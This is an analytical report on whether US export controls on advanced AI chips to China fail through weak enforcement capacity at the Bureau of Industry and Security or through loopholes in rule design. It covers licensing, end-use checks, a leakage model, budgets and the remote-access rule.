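# Does enforcement capacity or rule design decide whether AI controls work?

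## How export controls and sanctions are enforced

Export controls and sanctions are laws that limit what people and firms under a government's authority may trade, and with whom. An export control bans sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or requires the sender to get a licence first. Sanctions ban dealing with named people, firms, sectors or whole countries, and banks do much of the work of applying them. The United States has long used both against hostile governments and arms traffickers. Since October 2022 it has also used export controls to slow AI development in China, by restricting sales of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large models.

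Some export-controlled chips still reach forbidden buyers. Analysts variously attribute this to an enforcement agency with too little money and staff, rules that leave lawful ways around them, or officials who do not pursue violations they know about. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how enforcement works day to day.

### Who runs the two systems

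The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on dual-use items, which are civilian goods with military uses. The State Department leads a separate system for weapons. BIS also issues licences, which permit particular exports, often with conditions. According to BIS, relatively few dual-use exports need a licence. Whether one does depends on the item's technical characteristics, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

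The Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews export license applications with other agencies. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may each review an application and recommend that BIS approve it, deny it or return it without action. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to a committee chaired by Commerce, then to two higher interagency bodies, and as a last resort to the President. BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023.

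BIS also keeps the Entity List. It names foreign parties that US officials reasonably believe are involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending controlled goods to a listed party needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

The Treasury administers financial sanctions through its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC's main list holds thousands of names, and Americans must freeze the property of everyone on it and refuse to deal with them. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that, under the 50 Percent Rule, the ban also covers unlisted companies if listed persons together own half or more of them. Banks and other businesses use software to compare customers and payments with the lists. When a match is genuine, they freeze the money or refuse the transaction,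 and report to OFAC within ten business days.

Banks normally screen dollar payments for sanctions violations, but servers pass through no comparable check once they have left the United States. Export controls therefore rely more on the seller's honesty and on later inspections. BIS and OFAC can impose civil penalties but not prison sentences. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases, often on evidence that BIS's special agents have gathered.

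### Why chips became the lever on AI

Training a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, or "compute", and only a few companies can design and make the chips that supply it efficiently. Chips are also physical goods that have to be carried across borders and that inspectors can count, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also tried to control some model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS removed most of it from the regulations, including the category for model weights.

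*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule of 19 November, justifies controlling compute on security grounds. It argues that enough computing power lets a country train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reads the aim more broadly, as an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, military and civilian alike. The two aims imply different tests of whether the controls have worked.

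### One chip sale, step by step

Suppose a cloud provider in Malaysia orders 2,000 AI chips from an American company, and each chip is about as powerful as Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor.

The seller's first step is **classification**, which means working out which code on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control list fits the product. Advanced AI chips fall under code 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), a rating that rises with the number of operations a chip can do per second and with their numerical precision. Sellers do this work themselves, so the step fails when a seller misreads or misstates the specification. For direct sales of H200-class chips to China, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now requires an independent American laboratory to confirm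 the chips' performance before export, though the laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

On 19 November 2026, BIS added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Secretary had judged these countries to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, in which a lawfully sold item is passed to a buyer or country that the rules forbid. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports.

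Licence requirements depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the buyer operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The November 2026 rule also covers remote access, in which a company uses chips in a foreign data centre over a network without acquiring them. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from those countries. About 570 chips rated just under 21,000 TPP would reach that threshold, so the 2,000 in this order could easily exceed it. The remote-access requirement therefore depends on what the seller knows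 about its customer's customers, and BIS requires sellers to investigate.

Until January 2026, BIS would have presumed denial of a licence if the order had come directly from China. It now reviews such sales case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The applicant must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its US volume, and that the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

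Licensing decisions can rest on false or incomplete information. An applicant can name a false end user, and reviewers in other departments may lack facts that BIS holds. Officials at Defense and Energy told GAO that only a limited number of their staff could open the classified site where BIS stores its background reports on foreign buyers, and some reviewers had recommended denial simply to trigger the dispute procedure, in which BIS shares more. Defense officials also identified seven licences from which, they said, BIS had dropped conditions after the dispute committee had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing so in five cases and called the conditions redundant or irrelevant. Pressure from senior officials is another risk. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the head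 of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales.

When the goods ship, the exporter files an electronic record of what it sent and to whom. Diversion can begin as soon as the goods arrive. The Malaysian company may resell the servers, send them on through another country, or be a front with no data centre. It may also keep every chip in place and rent the machines to a forbidden customer. Renting to that customer needs a licence under the November rule, but no goods move, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

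BIS can make an **end-use check**, in which officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that an item is, or will be, where and with whom the exporter said. The fullest account of these checks is the *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. It covers exports that might reach Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but the procedure is the same for chips. An analyst in the United States picks a shipment, staff arrange the visit with the embassy and the host government, and an officer inspects the site and proposes a rating. The rating is favourable if the buyer is using the item as the rules require, unfavourable if there are signs of a breach, and unverified if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or had no office at the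 address. Of 676 checks, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

This step can fail simply because nobody checks. The auditors put coverage at under 1 percent of all items exported each year. BIS objected, with some justification, that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that farm produce needs no inspection. The share of risky shipments that officers visit would be a more useful figure, but BIS rejected the auditors' recommendation to work out how many of those shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push staff to hurry. BIS also cited the almost 20 percent of checks that had unfavorable or unverified results as proof that the checks work. That is fair evidence that analysts choose targets better than chance would, but it doesn't show how many violations went undetected in the unchecked shipments.

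An unfavourable check should produce a **lead**, the file from which an investigation starts, but analysts had opened none for seven of the 38 unfavourable checks. When a check is unverified, the analyst should put the buyer on an internal watch list within days, so that BIS examines its future licence applications more closely. In 15 of the 94 unverified cases this never happened, and in one it took 706 days. BIS generally needs four to five years to investigate and close a case, and a chip can do most of its useful work in that time. During the period under audit, BIS had opened 290 cases on exports to Russia or Belarus and closed seven.

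The last step in enforcement is a penalty or a listing. BIS can fine the seller or refer the matter to prosecutors, and it can restrict the foreign buyer through the Entity List or the milder Unverified List, which names parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Findings can lapse at this stage too. In one case, a company named as the final recipient in Hong Kong did not answer BIS's request for a visit and had no premises there. The inspecting officer recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody put the name forward. Supervisors blamed staff turnover, and BIS blamed heavy workload for the late watch-list entries. Both explanations point to a shortage of capacity, though they come from the agency under audit.

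### Three measures of success

People who argue about whether controls work often use different measures. The easiest to count is agency output, such as licences, checks, cases, fines and names on lists. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 185 parties to the Entity List in 2013 and 465 in 2023, and its end-use checks rose from 1,033 to 1,509. These figures show how busy an agency is, but a rise in cases might mean better detection, more smuggling, or both.

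A more relevant measure is leakage, the share of the controlled items a forbidden buyer wants that the buyer still obtains, lawfully or not. Researchers have to estimate it, because successful smugglers do not report themselves. Licence counts are a poor substitute because approved items may not have been delivered. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million that sellers had asked to send. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), it was unclear how many had arrived. A day earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story, had reported that Nvidia, the largest supplier, was no longer selling AI chips there.

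Governments ultimately care about the effect on the target's capability, which here means whether Chinese developers train weaker models, or train them later, than they otherwise would. Low leakage does not guarantee this effect, because a country can make its own chips or use the ones it has more efficiently. The effect is also hard to judge if nobody has said beforehand what would count as enough. GAO's *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025) found that the departments in charge had not tied their aims to measurable outcomes with targets. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) had already found that State, Commerce and the Treasury assessed the impact of sanctions on their targets without determining whether the sanctions worked. In an interview for GAO, Nagla'a El-Hodiri, who directed the 2025 work, gave a set percentage fall in Russia's oil export revenue as an example of a usable target.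 For chip controls, the equivalent might be a ceiling on the computing power that Chinese developers get from American designs.

### A simple model of leakage

The rival explanations for leakage fit into one line of arithmetic. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *u* be the share of the chips a forbidden buyer wants that it can obtain lawfully, through gaps in the rule. Let *d* be the share of violations that officials detect, and *a* the share of detected violations on which they act. Then leakage is

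L = u + (1 − u)(1 − d × a)

The first term, u, is the share of demand that the buyer can meet legally through gaps in the rules. The buyer can meet the rest, 1 − u, only by breaking the law, and gets whatever part of it officials do not both detect and act on. The controls therefore block a share 1 − L = (1 − u) × d × a of demand. To deny the buyer a chip, the rule has to cover the sale, and someone has to detect the breach and act on it.

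| Case | u | d | a | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Better detection | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.475 |
| Half the legal gap | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Officials act on one violation in five | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.93 |
| Better detection, same inaction | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.895 |

Because the terms multiply, the value of improving one depends on the others. Better detection cuts leakage by 17.5 percentage points when officials act on everything they find, but by only 3.5 points when they act on a fifth of it. The best remedy also depends on the starting values. With the values in the table, better detection reduces leakage more than halving the legal gap, *u*, does. If *u* is 0.7 instead, leakage starts at 0.85, and better detection lowers it to 0.775 while halving the gap lowers it to 0.675. Much of the disagreement over AI controls is therefore about the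 size of *u*. In the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, Karen Sutter lists advanced chips under licence and third-party computing among the parts of the supply chain still open to China. Licensed chips add to the buyer's capability even if the sale is considered a policy choice rather than a gap.

The model's worst flaw is that it treats its three terms as independent. When smuggling gets riskier, buyers rent more computing power abroad or buy chips that fall just outside the rule, which raises *u*. If better detection (d = 0.75) raises *u* from 0.3 to 0.5, leakage falls only from 0.65 to 0.625, and if *u* rises past about 0.53, the extra detection no longer reduces leakage. The model also counts a violation as blocked once officials act on it, which understates leakage when a fine comes four years after the chips arrive. But it overstates leakage by leaving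 out deterrence, since one well-publicised prosecution may stop sales that investigators would never have found.

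## The case that enforcement capacity decides

People who blame a shortage of enforcement capacity argue mainly from deterrence, which the leakage model leaves out. They can accept that the rules have gaps and that officials sometimes let a finding lapse. But they argue that an agency with too few investigators catches so few violators that sellers stop worrying about the law, and that better rules or firmer officials will change little until it has more investigators. In the model's terms, they think the main weakness is a low detection rate, *d*, which depends on money and staff.

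### A complaint from both parties

In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the agency had "been asked to do more in an era of strategic competition". He reported record numbers of convictions, administrative cases and end-use checks, and asked the committee to consider what keeping up that pace would take. The White House wanted $223 million for BIS, up from $191 million in each of the two previous years. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Eztevez Asks Hill for Funds to Meet Workload* compared these sums with the price of one F-35 fighter jet, about $109 million.

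Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under President Trump, has a much lower opinion of that record. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared testimony to the same committee on 14 July, Kessler (2026) called the earlier penalties "anemic" and said that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business". He said that penalties had since risen steeply, but that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He described enforcement resources as "spread too thin" and said the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". The two men's agreement about staffing is more interesting because they disagree about how well BIS enforced the rules before 2025.

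Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick adds a financial argument. In April 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, he told House appropriators that BIS was "the frontline" against Chinese efforts to get the best American chips, and that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), quotes him as putting the return at three to ten times an agent's cost each year. BIS had earlier calculated that each special agent had generated more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. A few very large settlements raise this average, so it is not a reliable guide to what an additional agent would bring in. Revenue is also a poor measure of enforcement, since an agency that deterred every violation would collect no fines.

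Many people outside the agency hold the same view. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told a House hearing in 2023 that the agency needed "at least a doubling of their current budget" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*, 2023). The Foundation for American Innovation's *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition* describes "serious gaps" in the agency's ability to enforce chip controls at scale. The conservative Heritage Foundation wanted cuts elsewhere in government but defended more money for BIS in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees export controls, said in February 2026 that controls are "only as effective as our ability to enforce them" (Kamlager-Dove's office, *RM Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

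### Budgets and posts since 2013

Judging by its totals, BIS does not look underfunded. GAO found that BIS's annual funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million. After inflation, the increase was 52 percent. The number of funded positions rose from 403 to 585.

Most of the new posts had nothing to do with export controls, however. Of the 182 that BIS gained, 104 went to an office it created in 2022 to keep foreign adversaries' technology out of American communications and computing supply chains. That office now works mainly on a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

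The division that reviews licence applications had 217 posts in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications rose by 53 percent, from roughly 114 per post to 174. The ratio is crude because the division has other duties, some of which shrank. Requests to classify goods fell by a third, and reviews of which department had jurisdiction over an item fell from 1,203 to 191. But the division also investigates whether imports threaten national security under Section 232, which lets the President impose tariffs, and BIS has opened about a dozen of these investigations since January 2025.

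Enforcement grew from 171 posts to 247, an increase of 44 percent. End-use checks rose by 46 percent, so each post produced about as many checks as before. Supporters of the capacity view can fairly take this as a sign that output follows staffing. But nobody has a count of violations, so it is unclear whether staffing kept up with them.

Some advocates overstate the shortage. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, told Congress that BIS's funding had been effectively flat since 2010 after inflation. GAO's figures, which begin in 2013, are consistent with this only if the budget lost about a third of its real value between 2010 and 2013. GAO's 2013 figure is somewhat low because Congress took back $8.2 million that year, but this explains only part of the discrepancy. The claim would be more accurate for export control work alone, because a good part of the later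 money went to the supply-chain office.

The more damaging finding is that BIS has not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. For that plan, staff estimated how often they did each task and how long it took, and recommended how the bureau should grow from 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the plan in BIS's budget requests for those years, and BIS could not confirm whether anyone had used it, because the employees who worked on it had left. Officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged forecasting more than a year ahead. Yet the Commerce Department hired a contractor to estimate the workload of the new supply-chain office, so such an estimate was feasible. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to draw up a long-term plan.

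### From thin staffing to weak deterrence

The argument starts with workload. Since 2020 the government has moved controls on some firearms from the State Department to BIS, imposed broad controls on trade with Russia and restricted advanced chips. Each change adds transactions that BIS has to police. Organised evasion has followed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FY27 BIS Funding Letter* (2026) cites Justice Department cases showing that smugglers took billions of dollars' worth of AI chips into China, often through shell companies. An investigator can work only so many cases at once. If violations multiply and the number of investigators does not, officials look into a smaller share of them, each investigation takes longer, and a seller considering a violation has less to fear.

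The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) that it had already reached this point. Its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while agents doing comparable work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations typically handled six to ten. BIS wrote that this load kept its agents from addressing many potential violations.

Economists have analysed the seller's side of this since Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s. A seller compares the gain from breaking the law, *g*, with the expected penalty, which is the probability of punishment, *p*, multiplied by its size, *F*. The violation pays if

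g > p × F

Suppose a reseller can make an extra $2 million by diverting $10 million worth of servers to a forbidden buyer. The numbers here are invented, except that the law does let BIS fine a seller up to twice the value of a transaction this size. If BIS always imposes the maximum, *F* is $20 million, and the diversion is profitable whenever the odds of a fine are below 10 percent. Suppose also that each year, sellers who stand to gain more than this one or who misjudge the odds commit 500 violations, and BIS has enough agents to close 60 cases.

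| Situation | Violations a year | Cases BIS can close | Odds of a fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 60 | 12% | $2.4m |
| New controls double violations | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | $1.2m |
| Other sellers see that cheating pays | 1,500 | 60 | 4% | $0.8m |
| BIS then doubles its staff | 1,500 | 120 | 8% | $1.6m |

At the start the reseller obeys the law because the expected fine exceeds the $2 million gain. Once violations double, the expected fine is less than the gain, and the reseller breaks the law. BIS cannot fix this with larger fines, because at odds of 6 percent the fine would have to exceed $33 million and the maximum is $20 million. Other sellers then make the same calculation, which lowers the odds further. By the last row BIS has twice its original staff and still fails to deter the reseller. It would have to close more than 150 cases a year, two and a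 half times the original number, to bring the odds back above 10 percent.

A shortage of investigators therefore costs more to fix late than to prevent, which helps make sense of Kessler's "orders of magnitude". It also makes the capacity view hard to test, because if enforcement does not improve after a budget rise, the view's supporters can always answer that the rise was too small.

Delay also weakens deterrence. At BIS's usual pace, a fine might come five years after the sale, and a reseller that discounts future losses at 10 percent a year would value a $20 million fine at about $12.4 million today. Even at the original 12 percent odds, the expected fine is only about $1.5 million, so the diversion is profitable. Agents with fewer cases each should finish them sooner, so extra staff could strengthen deterrence even if BIS caught no additional violators.

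The example favors the capacity view by assuming that BIS can collect the penalty. A shell company abroad may have no assets and may close the day after the servers arrive. *F* is then close to zero, and raising the odds of catching the company does little to deter it. Against such buyers, extra investigators help mainly if they stop the shipment or build a case against a supplier with something to lose. Sellers also have to know the odds of being caught, which they are more likely to learn from cases that other firms talk about than from the number of agents BIS employs.

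### The 2027 request in Congress

President Trump requested $450 million for BIS in his budget for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, up from the $235 million that Congress enacted for 2026. The White House Office of Management and Budget called the request the largest investment in the agency's history. In March 2025, the same office had moved to withhold about $20 million from BIS, more than a tenth of its budget, Axios reported in *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025).

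Most of the increase would go to enforcement. According to Kessler, the enforcement unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, its posts from 299 to 669, and the number of its officials abroad from 25 to 65. The 370 extra posts would be 290 agents, 57 people to generate leads and help prosecute cases, and 23 support specialists. BIS also wants 38 engineers to determine whether particular goods needed a licence and to testify about them in court. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, quotes the agency's promise that the new staff will make deterrence "unmistakable". Sheppard Mullin found that the request does not mention the backlog of licence applications.

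Congress has been sympathetic, but it has not yet provided the money. On 13 May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with the full $450 million by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The same bill would cut the Commerce Department's total funding by 8.8 percent (*Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*). The Senate committee's draft of 12 November, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would provide $414.2 million. That is $179 million above the 2026 level, almost exactly the increase Kessler wanted for the enforcement unit alone.

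Neither bill has become law. BIS began the fiscal year under a stopgap act, which generally limits agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. A House text of 8 December, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027, nearly halfway through the fiscal year. BIS must also recruit and train new agents, so few could be working cases before the fiscal year ends.

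Congress has given BIS less than requested before. For 2025, BIS received $191 million after the White House requested $223 million. For 2026, BIS wanted $303 million and the Senate committee offered $211 million, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). Both chambers later settled on $235 million.

### Do the numbers fit the workload?

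An obvious objection is that agency heads always want more money, and BIS's budget requests are weak evidence against it. The amount it requested doubled between the 2025 and 2027 budgets. For 2026, BIS asked for 473 enforcement posts and said that the 193 new agents among them would bring caseloads down to the FBI's level. Congress funded 299 posts. A year later BIS asked for 669, 41 percent more than its 2026 request. Its workload may have grown that fast, since chip smuggling cases multiplied in the meantime, but BIS would need to publish a count of its work and hours to show it.

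GAO looked for such a count and did not get one. BIS said it had used a staffing model in March 2024 to arrive at its proposed numbers, but when GAO asked for the analysis, the material BIS sent did not include the model. BIS's workload figures, such as totals of applications and checks, did not show how long each task takes or how many people it needs.

The comparison with the FBI is the closest thing to a public calculation, and it is rough. BIS had about 150 criminal investigators. If each carried 23 cases, there were about 3,450 cases in all, and 343 investigators would have about ten each, at the top of the six-to-ten range. But elsewhere in the budget document BIS gives the average load as 26 cases and another 19 leads, which would leave each agent with more than 11 cases. The calculation also assumes that the new agents would open no new cases, although BIS wants to hire them to find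 more violations. The request for engineers has a similar flaw. BIS said that 19 more would keep the ratio of technical staff to investigators close to the existing one to five. But 52 engineers for 343 investigators is closer to one to seven, and keeping the ratio at one to five would take about 36 new engineers instead of 19.

Careless arithmetic does not show that BIS has enough people. A BIS case may be smaller than an FBI case, but even if it took half the work, a caseload of 23 would still exceed the top of the FBI's range. Some of the people calling for more staff also have nothing to gain from a bigger budget. However, politicians can agree to increase the budget without settling what the controls should forbid. A member of Congress who wants to allow H200 chip sales to China and one who wants to ban them can both vote for more agents.

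The evidence that fits Kessler's position least well comes from his own testimony. He said that the penalties BIS imposed rose more than 18-fold between 2024 and 2025, while its budget stayed at $191 million. One or two large cases can produce a jump like that, so it does not prove that staffing is unimportant, but it suggests that BIS could have gotten more from its existing staff.

The capacity explanation is also convenient for the head of an agency under criticism. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked why BIS had not issued more rules or added more companies to the Entity List. Kessler argued that more enforcement was the better measure of national security, according to Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI* (2026). BIS needs Congress to fund more agents, but it can rewrite a rule without a new appropriation.

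## The case that rule design decides

People who blame the rules for leakage think BIS should have rewritten them earlier and better. If BIS caught every violation and acted on all of them, *d* and *a* in the leakage model would both equal 1, and leakage would equal *u*, the share of demand that a forbidden buyer can meet lawfully. Hiring more agents would not reduce that share, because agents cannot act against a legal sale.

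The wording of a rule also limits what agents can detect. A laboratory can measure how fast a chip runs, but only a few people may know that a Malaysian data centre's customer has a customer whose parent company is in Shenzhen, and they may have good reason to keep quiet. If a breach depends on a fact of that kind, *d* stays low at almost any budget. The chip rules are a fair test of this argument because BIS has revised them repeatedly since October 2022, often to stop something the earlier text allowed.

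### Thresholds, and the chips built to fit under them

The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions. One was processing performance of at least 4,800, on a scale close to the TPP rating that BIS uses now. The other was a link speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at a time, and slow links leave chips idle while data moves between them. But a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by lowering whichever figure was easier to lower.

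Nvidia did so within weeks. Its A100 processor had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and in November 2022 the company announced the A800 for Chinese customers, essentially the same chip with its links slowed to 400. The H800, a version of the more powerful H100 with links about half as fast, followed in 2023. Both kept the original chips' processing performance for AI work. The gap stayed open for 13 months, until 17 November 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia could lawfully sell to China during that time.

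The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition, so a rating of 4,800 TPP alone now required a licence. BIS also set lower limits for chips with high performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres). Without these limits, a maker could have sold small chips for customers to combine. Controls now applied from 2,400 TPP for densities of at least 1.6, and from 1,600 TPP for densities of at least 3.2. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) cited press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year.

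Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP rating of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its TPP rating was just over 1 percent below the limit at which the controls would have applied.

After the revision, Chinese buyers got much less from each chip than they had with the A800, because the H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. But BIS had set no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20's was slightly higher than the H100's. Memory bandwidth often determines how quickly a company can run a finished model for its users, so the H20 was good for serving models even though it was weak for training them.

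The government closed this gap in April 2025, nearly 17 months after the revision took effect, by informing Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended that month. High-bandwidth memory sold separately, which Chinese firms need for their own AI chips, stayed outside the controls for even longer. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists it among the categories BIS added in December 2024, 26 months after the first rule. When BIS eased its policy on China in January 2026, it limited memory bandwidth as well as TPP in the chips it would consider.

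### The AI Diffusion Rule

Tighter thresholds for China did nothing about chips that Chinese companies could obtain or use through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025, was meant to address this by requiring licences worldwide. It divided countries into three tiers: close allies were largely exempt, China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial, and most of the world fell in between. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota for each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could double its quota by making certain commitments to the United States.

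Supporters of the capacity view tend to overlook that a quota limits leakage even if nobody inspects a country's data centres. If the country can import only 50,000 chips, no more than 50,000 can leak out of it. But BIS did not count small orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips per buyer per year against the quota, so a smuggler with enough shell companies could have used that allowance many times over.

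The quotas were never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster connects the decision to protests from industry and American allies. A control that covers every country needs considerable support abroad, and a rule that would have closed many gaps achieves little if the next administration drops it within months.

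The replacement took 18 months. Until then, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. If BIS had enforced it, most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia or Singapore would have come under some form of American control in May 2025. Instead, BIS first required licences for those countries in November 2026.

### Parents and subsidiaries

Many of the rules depend on who the buyer is, and a company can change the buyer more cheaply than a manufacturer can redesign a chip. BIS long applied the Entity List only to the names and addresses on it. A listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and a seller who checked the subsidiary's name against the list would find no match. OFAC had already dealt with the same problem in financial sanctions through its 50 Percent Rule.

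BIS adopted the same standard on 29 September 2025. Under its Affiliates Rule, the restrictions on a listed company also covered any foreign firm that listed parties owned "50 percent or more, directly or indirectly". BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement in which, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), China suspended its new export controls on rare earths. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. So in early December 2026, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary could still buy many items that the parent could not.

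BIS's only estimate of the effect is that it would receive 245 fewer licence applications in the first year of the suspension, according to Policy Risk's *One-Year Halt on Tighter Export Rules for Watchlisted Firms*. That is well under 1 percent of the applications it processed in 2023. But sellers seldom apply for a licence that they expect BIS to refuse, so the estimate leaves out most of the trade that the rule would have stopped. Without the rule, the Entity List covers a new subsidiary only if BIS adds it by name. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) records 143 additions in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026.

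One licence requirement for AI chips depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered, and it applies whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. In the 13 months before this requirement took effect in November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could generally buy advanced chips without a licence.

In May 2025 the requirement itself came into doubt because of a drafting decision. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the most powerful chips from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether it had stopped enforcing that requirement too. On 31 May 2026, more than a year later, BIS issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had stayed in force throughout. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered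 Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

On BIS's reading, the rules were uncertain but never left a lawful gap. The uncertainty still matters for enforcement because prosecutors in a criminal case must prove that a seller broke the law wilfully. A seller accused of supplying a Chinese subsidiary in early 2026 could point to a year in which trade lawyers were asking whether such sales were lawful.

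### Renting instead of buying

The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap for rented chips to January 2009, when BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was outside the regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014, and the October 2022 rule did not change it. For the next four years, a company that could not import an H100 into Shanghai could generally rent one abroad.

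How much computing power Chinese companies obtained this way is uncertain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS did not quantify it when announcing the new rule. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in about two weeks after the rule took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This indirect figure probably overstates the Chinese share, because the same rule restricted chip sales to five countries, and Nvidia reportedly told its partners to halt server shipments to four of them. Even so, a large part of the industry evidently had plans that only the old rules allowed.

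The remote-access requirement of November 2026 depends on an exporter's "knowledge" of how the data centre will use the chips. It also requires a licence if a data centre begins supplying significant computing power to companies with a Chinese parent after receiving its chips. Data centres already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case, so a Chinese company may still rent large amounts of computing power if officials agree.

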